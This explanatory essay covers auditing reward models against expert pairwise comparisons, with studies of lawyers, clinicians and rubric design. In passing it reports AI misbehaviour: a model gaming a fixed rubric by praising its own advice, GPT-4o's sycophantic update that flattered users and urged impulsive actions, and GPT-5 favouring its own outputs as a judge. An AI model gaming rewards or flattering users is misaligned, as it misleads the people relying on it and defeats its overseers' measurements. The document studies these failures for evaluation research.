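# Expert pairwise comparisons as a check on reward models: what they reveal and where they mislead

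## What an expert comparison is and how it serves an audit

A reward model is an AI model that takes a task and an output and returns a number meant to predict how people would judge the output. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more common. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the scores are systematically wrong, the language model learns the error.

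An audit tests whether a reward model's scores match a judgment that was not used to train it. An expert comparison can provide such a judgment. A specialist, such as a lawyer or physician, sees two outputs for the same task and gives a verdict on which is better overall.

### Where the scores come from

Most reward models also learn from comparisons, but these usually come from hired annotators working across general topics. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), from the chip company Nvidia, the data company Scale AI sent each prompt, with two answers, to three to five annotators. Each annotator either chose one of six grades, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, with no option for a tie, or rejected both answers as invalid. The raw choices agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.489, where 1 means perfect agreement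 and 0 the level of chance. The researchers then kept the three most similar choices for each task, dropped the 10% of tasks where even those differed widely, and dropped the 22% where the choices averaged zero, favoring neither answer. Kappa rose to 0.878, and 7,118 pairs remained. This cleaning makes training easier, but it leaves the reward model trained mostly on cases where annotators readily agree.

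Suppose a developer now collects another thousand choices from the same annotators, and the reward model scores the chosen answer higher nine times out of ten. The model has learned how these annotators choose, but this test cannot establish whether they chose well, because any mistake they make regularly is in both the training data and the test.

An annotator may reward a confident tone even though the answer is wrong, an example given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In *But it sounded confident*, a study of how lay users handle medical advice from a chatbot, 115 people read inaccurate advice about chest pain. Only 42% rejected it as inaccurate, 27% thought it accurate, and the rest were undecided. Laypeople and professionals can also disagree about which answers are more helpful. In a study by Kim and colleagues, summarised in *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory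 service*, laypeople found ChatGPT's answers to questions about sleep more helpful than those of sleep specialists, while professionals found the specialists' answers more helpful.

Training can spread errors of this kind. A recorded choice includes the winner but not the reason. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), if winning answers in the data tend to be detailed or polite, the reward model may give more weight to detail and politeness everywhere, even on tasks where they are irrelevant to quality.

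The evidence is uneven on how far general preferences carry over to experts. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers, then turned the ratings into pairs. They used the pairs to test the three top available reward models from RewardBench, a public test of reward models on general tasks. The best of them matched the scientists' preferences on 53% of pairs for feasibility, 55% for probability of being true and 49% for novelty, where chance is 50%. A model that Bao and colleagues trained on biologists' ratings reached 62% to 69%. This is a harsh test for a general reward model, because the scientists were answering narrower questions than "which is better overall?"

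That same best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, did much better in law. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,331 pairs of legal answers in *LegalRewardBench*, and it scored the better answer higher in 78% of them. Most other purpose-built reward models did so in 63% to 71%. But Huang and colleagues kept only pairs that had a clear gap in quality and whose order a human checker had confirmed, which probably makes the task easier. A good result on general preferences is rather weak evidence of how a model will do in a particular field, so the auditor has to measure it there.

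### One comparison from start to finish

For example, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers for *JudgmentBench* and collected 1,530 comparisons on 30 tasks from commercial practice. One task is to find the provisions in a services agreement that a change of control of the company would trigger. The lawyer gets the task, the agreement and two AI-written answers, and must pick one of the answers. The instructions rule out ties, even when the choice feels like a coin toss. They allow up to 20 minutes, but the median comparison took just under two.

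The rest of the example is invented. Output A is short. It cites the clause that treats a merger as an assignment of the contract, with a warning that the other party could then terminate and a recommendation that the client get consent first. Output B has neat headings and a summary table and covers notice periods and payment terms, but it omits the clause, and the lawyer picks A.

The auditor then gives the reward model the same task with each output separately. The model scores A at 1.2 and B at 1.9. The lawyer chose A, so the auditor records a mismatch. If A had scored higher, the auditor would have recorded a match.

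The rate of agreement is the share of pairs on which two judges, or a judge and the reward model, choose the same output. A reward model chooses an output by giving it the higher score. Agreement is easy to confuse with the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a given output, or kind of output, is chosen. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues had a language model write answers at three levels of quality. The lawyers chose the higher-level answer in 66.9% of comparisons, which is its win rate. The rate of agreement happened to be nearly the same, at 66.2%. This is how often a lawyer's choice of level matched the majority of the other lawyers on the same task and the same two levels.

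The reward model may have scored B higher because of its headings and table. A feature like this is a confounder, meaning that it affects the verdict and is also correlated with quality, so it is hard to tell which of the two led to the verdict. Length is the best-known example. In *JudgmentBench*, the higher-quality answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so a judge that always picked the longer answer would have seemed highly accurate.

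*CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure in medicine. Four physicians, two in orthopaedics and two in family medicine, compared pairs of AI-written reasoning about hospital patients without knowing which system had produced which. Five language models then picked the better output in the same pairs, and the researchers checked those picks against the verdicts that both physicians in a specialty shared. Agreement ranged from 69% to 86% on the family-medicine cases and from 43% to 78% on the orthopaedic ones. These were general language models working from a prompt, whereas a reward model would score each output, but agreement is calculated the same way. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the lowest agreement in both specialties, and it picked its own output whenever that was one of the two.

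### The Bradley-Terry model

In the invented example the scores differed by 0.7. To say what such a difference means one needs the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each item a single strength and derives the chance of winning from the difference in strengths. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Equal strengths give 50%. A difference of 0.7 gives 1 / (1 + 0.497), or about 67%. A difference of 1.4 gives about 80%.

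Most reward models learn through this formula. Training treats the two scores as strengths and adjusts them until the outputs that annotators chose have a high chance of winning. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the chance the model gave to the annotator's choice. With a gap of 0.7, the penalty is about 0.40 if the chosen output had the higher score and about 1.10 if it had the lower one. Only the gap affects the penalty, so adding ten to both scores would change nothing, and a score of 1.9 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore describes a reward model as a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device.

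Under the formula, scores of 1.9 for B and 1.2 for A mean that B should win two out of three comparisons. The lawyer's single choice of A is therefore weak evidence against the reward model on its own. It would be stronger evidence if experts chose the higher-scoring output in only 45 of 100 pairs with that gap.

Auditors can also use the formula to turn the experts' verdicts into a ranking. Yang and colleagues did this to estimate a strength for each quality level on each task. Both uses depend on the same two assumptions.

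1. There is one scale of quality. Accuracy, safety and clarity all have to fold into a single number. It follows that if A beats B 67% of the time and B beats C 67% of the time, A must beat C 80% of the time. A stable cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, cannot occur.
2. The verdict depends only on the two items. It must not matter which one the expert reads first, what else the expert has seen that day, or which expert is judging.

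The basic formula also has no place for ties, a limit that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists beside these.

Real experts can violate the assumptions quite badly. In the study by Nagar and colleagues, the orthopaedic surgeons chose the researchers' own model over GPT-5 in 85.6% of comparisons, and the family physicians did so in 48.0%. The formula converts the first figure to a strength difference of about 1.8 and the second to one slightly below zero, so a single value fitted to the pooled verdicts would describe neither group. The physicians' comments suggest why they differed. The surgeons wanted an exhaustive list of possibilities, since missing one could be negligence, while the family physicians wanted the answer first and saw exhaustive testing as a waste of resources. Each group had only two physicians, and the groups judged different cases, so the cases may account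 for part of the gap.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

The case for asking experts to compare things rather than give marks out of ten goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. His *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) considered how people judge things like handwriting, for which there is no ruler. A person's impression of the same specimen varies from one occasion to the next around a most common value. These fluctuations rarely reverse the order of two specimens that are far apart in quality, but they often do if the two are close. The distance between the specimens can therefore be estimated from how often one beats the other, without anyone having to name a number. Bradley and Terry's formula uses the same idea with a slightly different curve. The simpler versions of Thurstone's law assume that the excellence a judge sees in one specimen has no influence on what the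 judge sees in the other. Thurstone also wrote that a group of judges can stand in for a single judge only if it "is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular elements of the specimen, as the surgeons and the family physicians seem to be.

Newer data mostly support comparing answers over rating them. Wang and colleagues had annotators compare answers and also rate each one's helpfulness on a five-point scale. When two answers received the same rating, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the scale was too coarse to record some differences that people could see.

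In professional fields, the main alternative to comparison is the rubric, a list of criteria fixed in advance that an expert uses to score one output. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* used both methods. Rubric scores put the higher-quality answer ahead in 54.2% of pairs, counting ties as half, while direct comparison did so in 66.9%. A rubric evaluation took a median of 4.7 minutes and a comparison 1.9. The accuracy gap may overstate the advantage of comparison, because quality and length were closely linked in those answers, and a different set of rubrics might have done better. A rubric also shows which criterion an output failed, whereas the verdict on the services agreement records only that the expert chose A.

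### Sound verdicts and matching scores

When an auditor reports that a reward model agrees with experts on 80% of pairs, the share it scores correctly may be higher or lower, because the experts' verdicts can be wrong. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 blinded comparisons by more than 700 clinicians. For 5,168 of them, they could compare the verdict with the same clinician's ratings of both answers. In 46.0% of these 5,168 comparisons, the chosen answer was rated no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one, and in 4.0% it was rated lower. Both answers may have been perfectly safe in many of the 46.0%, so that figure is not an error rate. It does mean that something other than safety often decided the verdict, which matters if the audit is meant to check safety.

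The same thing could have happened with the services agreement. If the lawyer had been in a hurry and picked B for its table, the audit would have counted the reward model's higher score for B as a match, despite the missing clause. An auditor has to check separately whether the experts' verdicts are sound and whether the reward model matches them.

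## What experts' overall verdicts capture

An auditor could ask experts about accuracy, completeness and clarity separately instead of asking for an overall verdict. One argument for an overall choice, from Thurstone, is that people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can score either one. Another is that experts know more about quality than they can write down beforehand. A lawyer may recognize a persuasive argument without being able to list what makes it persuasive, and a rubric contains only what its author thought of. But an overall choice also lets experts weigh things that shouldn't count. Agreement among experts doesn't rule this out, because they may all be responding to the same surface features.

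### A test with lawyers

Testing whether overall choices or rubrics track quality better requires a measure of quality independent of both. Such measures are rare in law. A researcher could ask lawyers to pick which of two briefs the winning side filed, but the outcome also depends on the facts and the law, so the better brief can lose. Yang and colleagues therefore created the differences in quality themselves.

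The study's 30 tasks, 16 from transactional practice and 14 from litigation, came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection that former lawyers at large firms wrote for the legal AI company Harvey. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered each task under three sets of instructions. One set required it to be excellent, one good and one intermediate in all six of these respects: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. The model wrote 50 answers to each task at each level, so two lawyers seldom saw the same answer.

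The 51 lawyers had between 3 and 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. Eleven worked at two large American firms and took part pro bono, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. Each lawyer received the tasks in random order and alternated between comparing answers and applying a rubric, so nobody did both on the same task. On a comparison task, the lawyer saw three answers, one from each level, and gave a verdict on each pair. On a rubric task, the lawyer scored each of the three answers against criteria that legal experts had written for that task. The lawyers produced 1,530 verdicts and 1,539 rubric scores.

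The researchers measured success by the win rate of the higher-level answer and by the rank correlation between the intended order of the three levels and the order from the lawyers' judgments. To get the lawyers' order for each task, they pooled all the judgments on it, using Bradley-Terry strengths for the comparisons and average scores for the rubrics. The correlation is 1 if the orders match, 0.5 if two neighboring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed.

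| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks where pooled judgments put good above intermediate | 93% | 60% |
| Tasks where they put excellent above good | 83% | 53% |
| Tasks where they put excellent above intermediate | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

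Comparisons did better on every line. The 95% confidence intervals for the difference are 0.49 to 1.02 in rank correlation and 6.7 to 18.6 percentage points in win rate, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The quality labels are an imperfect standard of correctness, because "excellent" describes the instruction the model got, and the text it wrote may not meet that standard. A lawyer with more than 30 years in practice found the differences realistic. But when the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to pick the better answer, it preferred excellent to good in only 69 of 100 pairs and good to intermediate in 67. Other setups had given agreement of up to 90%, but the researchers chose a harder one to keep the comparisons from being trivial. Some lawyers who chose the lower level may therefore have been right about the two texts, so 66.9% is not the share of verdicts that were correct. The lawyers'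 preference for excellent answers also did not hold in a follow-up in which the weaker answers were longer.

The lawyers saved a lot of time, but their verdicts may have been less careful as a result. Some tasks came with documents of more than 100 pages, which the instructions allowed lawyers to skim or search. In two minutes, a lawyer can form an impression of two long answers but can hardly check their claims against such a document. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have saved time partly through shortcuts, such as favoring the longer answer.

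### Why the pooled figure is so much higher

A correlation of 0.908 sounds like near-perfect judgment, while 66.9% sounds closer to guessing. Both figures come from the same verdicts. Suppose each lawyer picks the higher-level answer with probability p, independently of the others, and the majority of n lawyers decides (n being odd). Then the chance that the majority picks the higher level is

P(majority picks the higher level) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over all k greater than n/2

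where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k lawyers out of n. With p = 0.669, one lawyer picks the higher level 67% of the time, a majority of five does so 79% of the time, and a majority of 17 does so 93% of the time. Seventeen is the average number of verdicts in the study for each task and pair of levels. The pooled comparisons in the table, with their 83% to 97%, are about as good as this simple calculation predicts.

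The same reasoning explains why two lawyers agreed so rarely. If each independently picks the higher level with probability 0.669, both pick the higher level 44.8% of the time and both pick the lower one 11.0% of the time, so they agree 55.7% of the time after rounding. The researchers found 55.3% agreement. This figure does not measure how much two lawyers would disagree about an identical pair, because they usually compared different answers from the same two levels.

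Which number matters depends on the audit. Pooling many verdicts gives a fairly dependable ranking of three systems by lawyers' preference. But if an auditor checks a reward model pair by pair, with one verdict on each pair, the results include the noise in single verdicts. In this study, a reward model that always gave the higher score to the higher level would have matched only 66.9% of the verdicts.

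Pooling also cancels only errors that vary between lawyers. If most lawyers lean the same way for a bad reason, a larger panel will produce the wrong ranking with more confidence. Rubrics carry a similar risk, because everyone who applies a rubric misses what it leaves out. If its criteria favor the wrong level on average, adding scorers will not help.

### Whether other rubrics would do better

The rubrics in this study were poor at separating these particular answers. Yang and colleagues compared the points that answers from different levels received on each criterion, and about three-quarters of these comparisons were ties. When an excellent answer was compared with an intermediate one, the excellent answer got more points in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%. Some rubrics were also very short. The one for the services agreement task described earlier has three criteria, and the one for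 a task about proxy statements has two, which leaves a lawyer few ways to record that one answer is better argued.

In a sample of 84 criteria, 67 concerned one of the six aspects of quality that the researchers had varied, predominantly completeness, so the subject of the criteria was largely not the problem. Most of the other 17 concerned formatting, style or penalties for errors.

Like the lawyers, all eight language models tested recovered the intended levels better by comparing answers than by applying the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 reached a win rate of 89.0% with comparisons and 46.5% with rubrics, which is below chance. The scoring rules partly explain the gap for GPT-5.4, which gave better answers more points for their content but also deducted more for faults. Removing the deductions raised the share of tasks on which it scored excellent answers above intermediate ones from 37% to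 83%. The same change raised the share for human scores only from 57% to 63%, so deductions explain little of the lawyers' result.

Comparisons had a higher win rate than rubrics by 18.7 percentage points among lawyers with four to seven years of practice, but by only 5.0 points among those with 20 years or more. The latter chose the higher-level answer in only 55.7% of their comparisons. If comparisons did better mainly because they draw on knowledge that experts cannot put into words, the most experienced lawyers should have benefited most. The pattern fits better with the simpler explanation that comparing is easier than scoring, although the most experienced group had just seven lawyers, and perhaps they valued things that the researchers had not varied.

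Research on rubrics suggests that the legal rubrics could have been better. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which examines medical benchmarks, lists "missing criteria" and "low signal" among the faults it found. "Low signal" means near-equal scores for answers of substantively different quality, which describes the legal rubrics fairly well. The way a rubric is written can also considerably change how many wrong outputs it passes. In *RubricCraft* (2026), Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft had a language model write rubrics for spreadsheet tasks in two ways. Rubrics based only on the task and the starting workbook passed 42.6% of 312 wrong outputs. Rubrics from a longer procedure, which also used a sample solution and tested the criteria on an actual attempt, passed 29.5%.

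Rubrics can help predict overall verdicts. *ResearchQA* (2025) had experts in scholarly fields compare answers side by side, and language models agreed with the experts' choices more often when given rubrics. *JudgmentBench* is therefore good evidence that comparisons beat 30 particular rubrics on answers that differed in every respect. Better rubrics would probably narrow the gap, and Yang and colleagues have released the answers and verdicts so that others can try writing them.

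### What experts notice that crowds miss

If expert comparisons are meant to add knowledge that ordinary annotators lack, experts should choose for different reasons than those annotators do. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) give some early evidence of this in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. They hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, through a freelancing site. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in the field. The experts compared pairs of answers to questions from two Reddit forums, chose the better one and wrote a paragraph explaining why. In some pairs both answers came from Reddit users, and in others one came from GPT-3, a now very old language model. The experts gave 260 judgments on 140 pairs and reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

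The researchers took 50 written reasons from the experts and 50 from crowdworkers who had compared answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that looked up web pages. They noted which qualities each reason mentioned and which of those had decided the choice. Factuality came up in 36 of the expert reasons and 20 of the crowd reasons. For example, on a question about whether the body absorbs all blood clots, the expert marked an answer down because it described blood thinners as breaking up clots, which they cannot do. A crowdworker could mostly check only whether the documents that came with an answer supported it.

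Completeness was the deciding factor in 12 of the experts' reasons and 6 of the crowdworkers', a difference that could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. The crowdworkers more often chose an answer for being concise or specific, which a person can judge without knowing the subject. But the most common deciding factor in both groups was how easy the answer was to understand. Experts seem to have noticed more factual errors, but they still often chose based on something else.

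The two groups are only loosely comparable. They saw different questions, with answers from different systems. The experts had to give reasons, while the crowdworkers could leave them out, and the experts' reasons were about three times as long, which left more room to mention factuality or anything else. A stated reason may also differ from the real one. The gap of 36 to 20 is too wide to be due to chance alone, but it is unclear how much of it is due to expertise.

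Experts also disagreed with each other, and in the fields with more than one expert, their kappa ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues attribute this to experts valuing qualities differently, and they doubt that a single score for "overall" quality means much. That is a serious objection to using overall verdicts. But a reward model also has to weigh these qualities against each other, and the auditor may want to know whether it does so roughly as experts would.

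In an early version of such an audit, the study's researchers trained two models on thousands of the crowdworkers' choices and tested them on 129 of the expert pairs. The models picked the expert's choice 67% and 69% of the time, while two experts agreed on about 80% of pairs. Always picking the longer answer would have scored 68%, so training on the crowdworkers' choices made the models almost no better at predicting the experts' preferences than length alone.

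### Errors that nobody listed

Overall comparisons can catch a fault that nobody thought to look for, which is perhaps the most attractive argument for them. Hasanbeig and colleagues give an invented example. A user asks for a column of totals in a sales workbook, and the rubric checks that the column exists, that the sums are right and that the other sheets are unchanged. One attempt enters a formula in each row. Another pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers, which will be wrong as soon as somebody edits the sales figures. Both satisfy the rubric, but someone who sees them side by side can notice the difference, realize that it matters and choose the formulas.

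In an audit, a reward model that preferred the pasted totals would produce a mismatch, but the auditor would not yet know the cause. If many such mismatches turn up, the auditor may find the common fault by reading them together. The auditor can then write a criterion for that fault and test the reward model on examples made for the purpose.

Comparing outputs helps only if they differ in the relevant respect. Hasanbeig and colleagues had an AI system compare attempts from three families of language models and repair the rubrics where the attempts differed in ways the criteria did not cover. AI reviewers checked 19 of these repairs and judged 11 helpful, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. One harmful repair made a rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. Human experts can recognize a shared mistake from their own knowledge, but they cannot report it if they can only choose one of two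 outputs.

People seem to discover criteria as they look at outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners grade a language model's outputs as good or bad and write criteria for an automatic grader. The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but grading kept changing their criteria, and some went back to revise earlier grades. The researchers call this criteria drift, and it implies that no one can write a complete rubric before seeing any outputs.

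Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked experts in nutrition and mathematics teaching, as well as lay users and five language models, to write criteria both before and after seeing an output. The experts added criteria in response to errors in the output, but the models did not. Still, the experts often thought of their fact-based criteria from reading the task alone, so a list written in advance can capture much of what they know. Participants in both studies looked at single outputs, so the studies are better evidence for the value of looking at outputs than for the value of comparing them.

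The closest thing to direct evidence comes from medicine. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where clinicians ask their own medical questions and see answers from two anonymous models, chosen at random from 12. They can prefer either answer, call a tie or reject both, and may add a reason. By November 2025 the site had collected 1,571 preferences from 357 users with medical credentials, and half of the choices took less than 55 seconds.

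Some of the clinicians caught errors that no one could have listed in advance. In one case, a model correctly identified a tangle of protein typical of Alzheimer's disease in an image of brain tissue, and the clinician pointed out that the other model had described a balloon-shaped structure that was not there. Another clinician noticed that a model seemed to have cited a reference that does not exist. In a third case, both models were wrong about a tissue sample, and one had mistaken brain for liver, but a forced choice between the two answers would still have produced a winner.

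Catching these errors required someone who knew what the tissue looked like, but it is less clear that it required a comparison. A rubric could include a general penalty for invented facts, as the legal rubrics in *JudgmentBench* did for hallucinations. A pathologist applying it to a single answer would presumably have caught the invented structure too.

Clinicians gave a reason for only 153 of their 1,571 preferences (9.7%). A language model classified about a third of these reasons as concerning depth and detail, and about a fifth, or roughly 30, as concerning accuracy. Wu and colleagues did not check how many errors the clinicians overlooked, and they warn that clinicians may prefer answers that are wrong but persuasive. Formatting also influenced the clinicians' choices somewhat.

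### Comparisons by a model, and testers without comparisons

Some developers now use comparisons to find missing criteria while a model is in training, though a language model makes the comparisons. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a model in training can learn to exploit a fixed rubric. For instance, the model may begin its answer by calling its advice the most relevant, and the automatic grader may accept this claim. A rubric that lists only the merits of a good answer has no penalty for this.

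Their method, OnlineRubrics, pairs an answer from the model in training with one from an earlier version of it. OpenAI's o3-mini receives the task, the existing rubric and both answers, lists differences that the rubric does not cover, and turns the important ones into new weighted criteria. Eight such pairs per task leave about eight new criteria after duplicates are removed, and these join the rubric for the next training step. The researchers also show mathematically that if the true value of an answer is a weighted sum of criteria, the largest possible error in the direction of training grows with the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric.

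Rezaei and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, in several ways and measured how often a language-model judge preferred its answers on the public test AlpacaEval. Training on human-written rubrics alone gave a win rate of 46.4%. Adding criteria that o3-mini had drawn from single answers raised it to 48.1%. Adding criteria drawn from pairs of answers instead raised it to 54.0% or 55.0%, depending on which earlier version of the model supplied the second answer. Correcting for answer length removes much of the pairwise advantage, with win rates of 28.0% for rubrics alone, 29.4% with single-answer criteria, and 31.5% or 30.4% with pairwise criteria. On the researchers' own science and mathematics tasks, one pairwise variant beat the single-answer method by about four points and the other fell just short of it. These results show that comparing answers can bring out useful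 criteria, but they don't show whether human experts would find the same criteria or better ones.

Experts can sense a fault that metrics miss. The best-known case, which did not involve pairwise comparisons, is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025. It made the model, one of those behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated evaluations had generally looked good before the launch, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, and it went ahead because users had responded well. It began withdrawing the update three days later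 and wrote that launching had been the wrong decision.

Training was part of the cause. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The testers had formed an overall impression by spending a long time with the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", rather than by choosing between two outputs. OpenAI's trials with ordinary users do collect side-by-side choices, among other data, and the trial of this update looked favorable. The testers did not identify the fault, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The episode is a reason to take an expert's vague unease seriously, but it is weak evidence for pairwise comparison. OpenAI also does not report how often its testers feel uneasy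 about an update that turns out to be fine.

Direct evidence that expert comparisons catch unanticipated errors is therefore thin, and most of it consists of a few dozen comments by clinicians. None of these studies measured how often experts preferred the other output because of an error the rubric didn't cover. An auditor could test this on a small scale by having one specialist plant a serious error in a copy of each of several good outputs, then asking other experts to choose between the original and the copy. Another group would score the same outputs with a rubric written before anyone had chosen the errors. If the experts chose the original much more often than the rubric scored it higher, the auditor would have a reason to rely on overall verdicts for errors of that kind.

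## Choosing the pairs, the experts and the question

The same automatic score can look good or poor depending on which outputs the experts compare. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts rank research reports from six AI systems and checked the rankings against scores from a language model. The scores matched the experts on 83.7% of pairs when one report came from the best system and the other from the worst, but on 43.4% when the reports came from the two best systems. The experts could declare ties, so chance is below 50%. An audit therefore has to report how the auditor chose the pairs, and also who the experts were and which answers they could give.

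### Random pairs and close pairs

To estimate how often a reward model agrees with experts in ordinary use, the auditor should draw pairs at random from that use. The tasks should come from real users, and the outputs should come from the models the reward model will score. The auditor should not look at the scores before choosing the pairs.

Any other selection changes what the result describes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare two answers to their own ChatGPT queries, one of which drew on stored information about them. The researchers started with 100 pairs per person and kept the 15 in which a language model found the largest differences due to that information. This is a sensible way to study the effect of memory, but the preferences may not hold for the other 85 pairs.

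Random samples contain many pairs of nearly equal quality, and experts agree less on those. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, two experts agreed on 73.1% of pairs from the best and worst systems, but on only 55.3% of pairs from the two best. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern. If two outputs differ in strength by 3, each expert picks the stronger one 95% of the time, and two experts agree 91% of the time. Agreement falls to 68% at a difference of 1.4, 56% at 0.7 and 50% when there is no difference. Even careful experts can therefore have low agreement when the pairs are close.

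Training depends on close pairs, because the reward model often has to rank several answers that one language model wrote to the same task. It is therefore better to include both close pairs and clearer ones, and to report agreement for each kind. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a test of reward models for AI agents, mixes pairs that are one point apart on a five-point scale with pairs at least two points apart. However, it leaves out every pair whose order a further AI judge did not confirm, which probably removed some of the hardest ones.

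Some disagreement remains even when pairs are selected strictly. For *LegalRewardBench*, Huang and colleagues required the scores of the two legal answers to differ by at least 10%, in addition to the human check of their order. When annotators judged 5% of the pairs again without seeing the earlier labels, agreement was only about 80%.

### Pairs on which reward models disagree

Random sampling spends many verdicts on pairs that almost any reward model gets right. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, instead looked for the pairs on which two reward models differ most. They first rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B and outputs x and y, the discrepancy is then

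D = |[A(x) − A(y)] − [B(x) − B(y)]|

For example, if A scores the outputs 0.9 and 0.3 while B scores them 0.4 and 0.6, then D = |0.6 − (−0.2)| = 0.8.

The researchers used 1,000 prompts from six public tests, rewritten so that the reward models were less likely to have seen them in training. Five language models, drawn at random from a pool of 20, answered each prompt, and ten reward models scored the answers. For each of the 45 possible match-ups between reward models, the researchers selected the ten pairs of answers with the largest discrepancy, 450 in all. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, then picked the better answer in each pair. A reward model won a point when it made the same choice and its opponent did not, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the points into a ranking.

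The ranking differed considerably from the one on RewardBench 2, a public test with a fixed set of answers. The winner, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, matched the judge on 91.6% of its pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which does much better on RewardBench 2, came last with 24.9%.

Neither percentage estimates how often a model is right in general. If two reward models choose opposite answers, exactly one of them matches the judge, so their average on such pairs is 50% however good or bad they are. The average over the ten models in the study is 49.9%. A model that matched the judge on only 24.9% of these pairs could still be right on most ordinary pairs.

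Pairs with disagreement can, however, show how much better one model is than another, if the auditor draws them at random from all the pairs on which the two choose differently. Then

A's accuracy − B's accuracy = share of pairs with opposite choices × (A's accuracy on those pairs − B's accuracy on those pairs)

Suppose reward models A and B choose differently on 20% of pairs, and experts side with A on 60% of these. A is then more accurate overall by 0.20 × (0.60 − 0.40), or four percentage points. The models' scores are enough to find the 20%, so experts need to judge only the pairs where the models disagree. The formula doesn't work if experts judge only the most extreme disagreements, because these may not resemble the others.

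The main advantage of the competition is that it took only 450 verdicts, whereas judging every pair of answers would have taken 10,000. It also did better than a random sample of the same size, which is a fairer comparison. Over five repetitions with new prompts and answers, the competition's ranking stayed nearly the same, while rankings from randomly selected pairs varied a lot.

Luo and colleagues also had three researchers in language processing judge 200 of the selected pairs. The researchers' majority choice matched Claude's on 94.5%, so people could apparently settle most of these disputes easily. An auditor can therefore find faults by reading a few dozen such pairs and seeing what one of the reward models got wrong. But the researchers were not experts in the subjects of the prompts, and they may have favored the same surface features as Claude.

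The method also misses any fault that the reward models share. If both give a high score to confident nonsense, the discrepancy is small and the pair never reaches the judge. This is a serious limitation because reward models often learn from similar data. An auditor who selects pairs by disagreement still needs some random pairs to catch shared faults.

Training on the selected pairs can also help improve a reward model. Luo and colleagues trained one further on 4,500 of them and raised its overall score on RewardBench 2 from 56.8% to 59.9%, although it got worse on two of the six categories. Pairs used for training can no longer be used to audit the same model.

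### Outputs with high scores

Training pushes a language model toward outputs with high scores, but random pairs may contain few of them. To get such outputs, the auditor can have the language model write several answers to a task and keep the one with the highest score. Experts then compare this answer with a random one from the same batch. If the reward model works, they should prefer the selected answer, and do so more often as the batch grows. If the selected answer's score keeps rising but its win rate stalls or falls, the selection has begun to favor answers that the reward model overrates.

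Some of this is unavoidable. A score can be thought of as quality plus error, so choosing the highest score favors answers whose errors raise their scores. If quality and error are independent and follow the same bell curve, error accounts for half of the gain in score from choosing the top-scoring answer. That answer is still better on average than one chosen at random. But if a few bad answers get enormous scores, the top-scoring answer in a large batch will usually be one of them.

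Huang and colleagues tried a small version of this with legal tasks. A language model wrote four answers to each of 100 tasks from two public tests, and ten judges, including four reward models, each selected one answer per task. Without selection, a single answer averaged 51.0 points. The best reward model raised this to 52.4, and the worst lowered it to 50.9. The ten judges ranked in almost the same order as on *LegalRewardBench*, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This is encouraging for the use of ordinary pairs as a predictor, but choosing one of four answers puts much less pressure on a reward model than training does.

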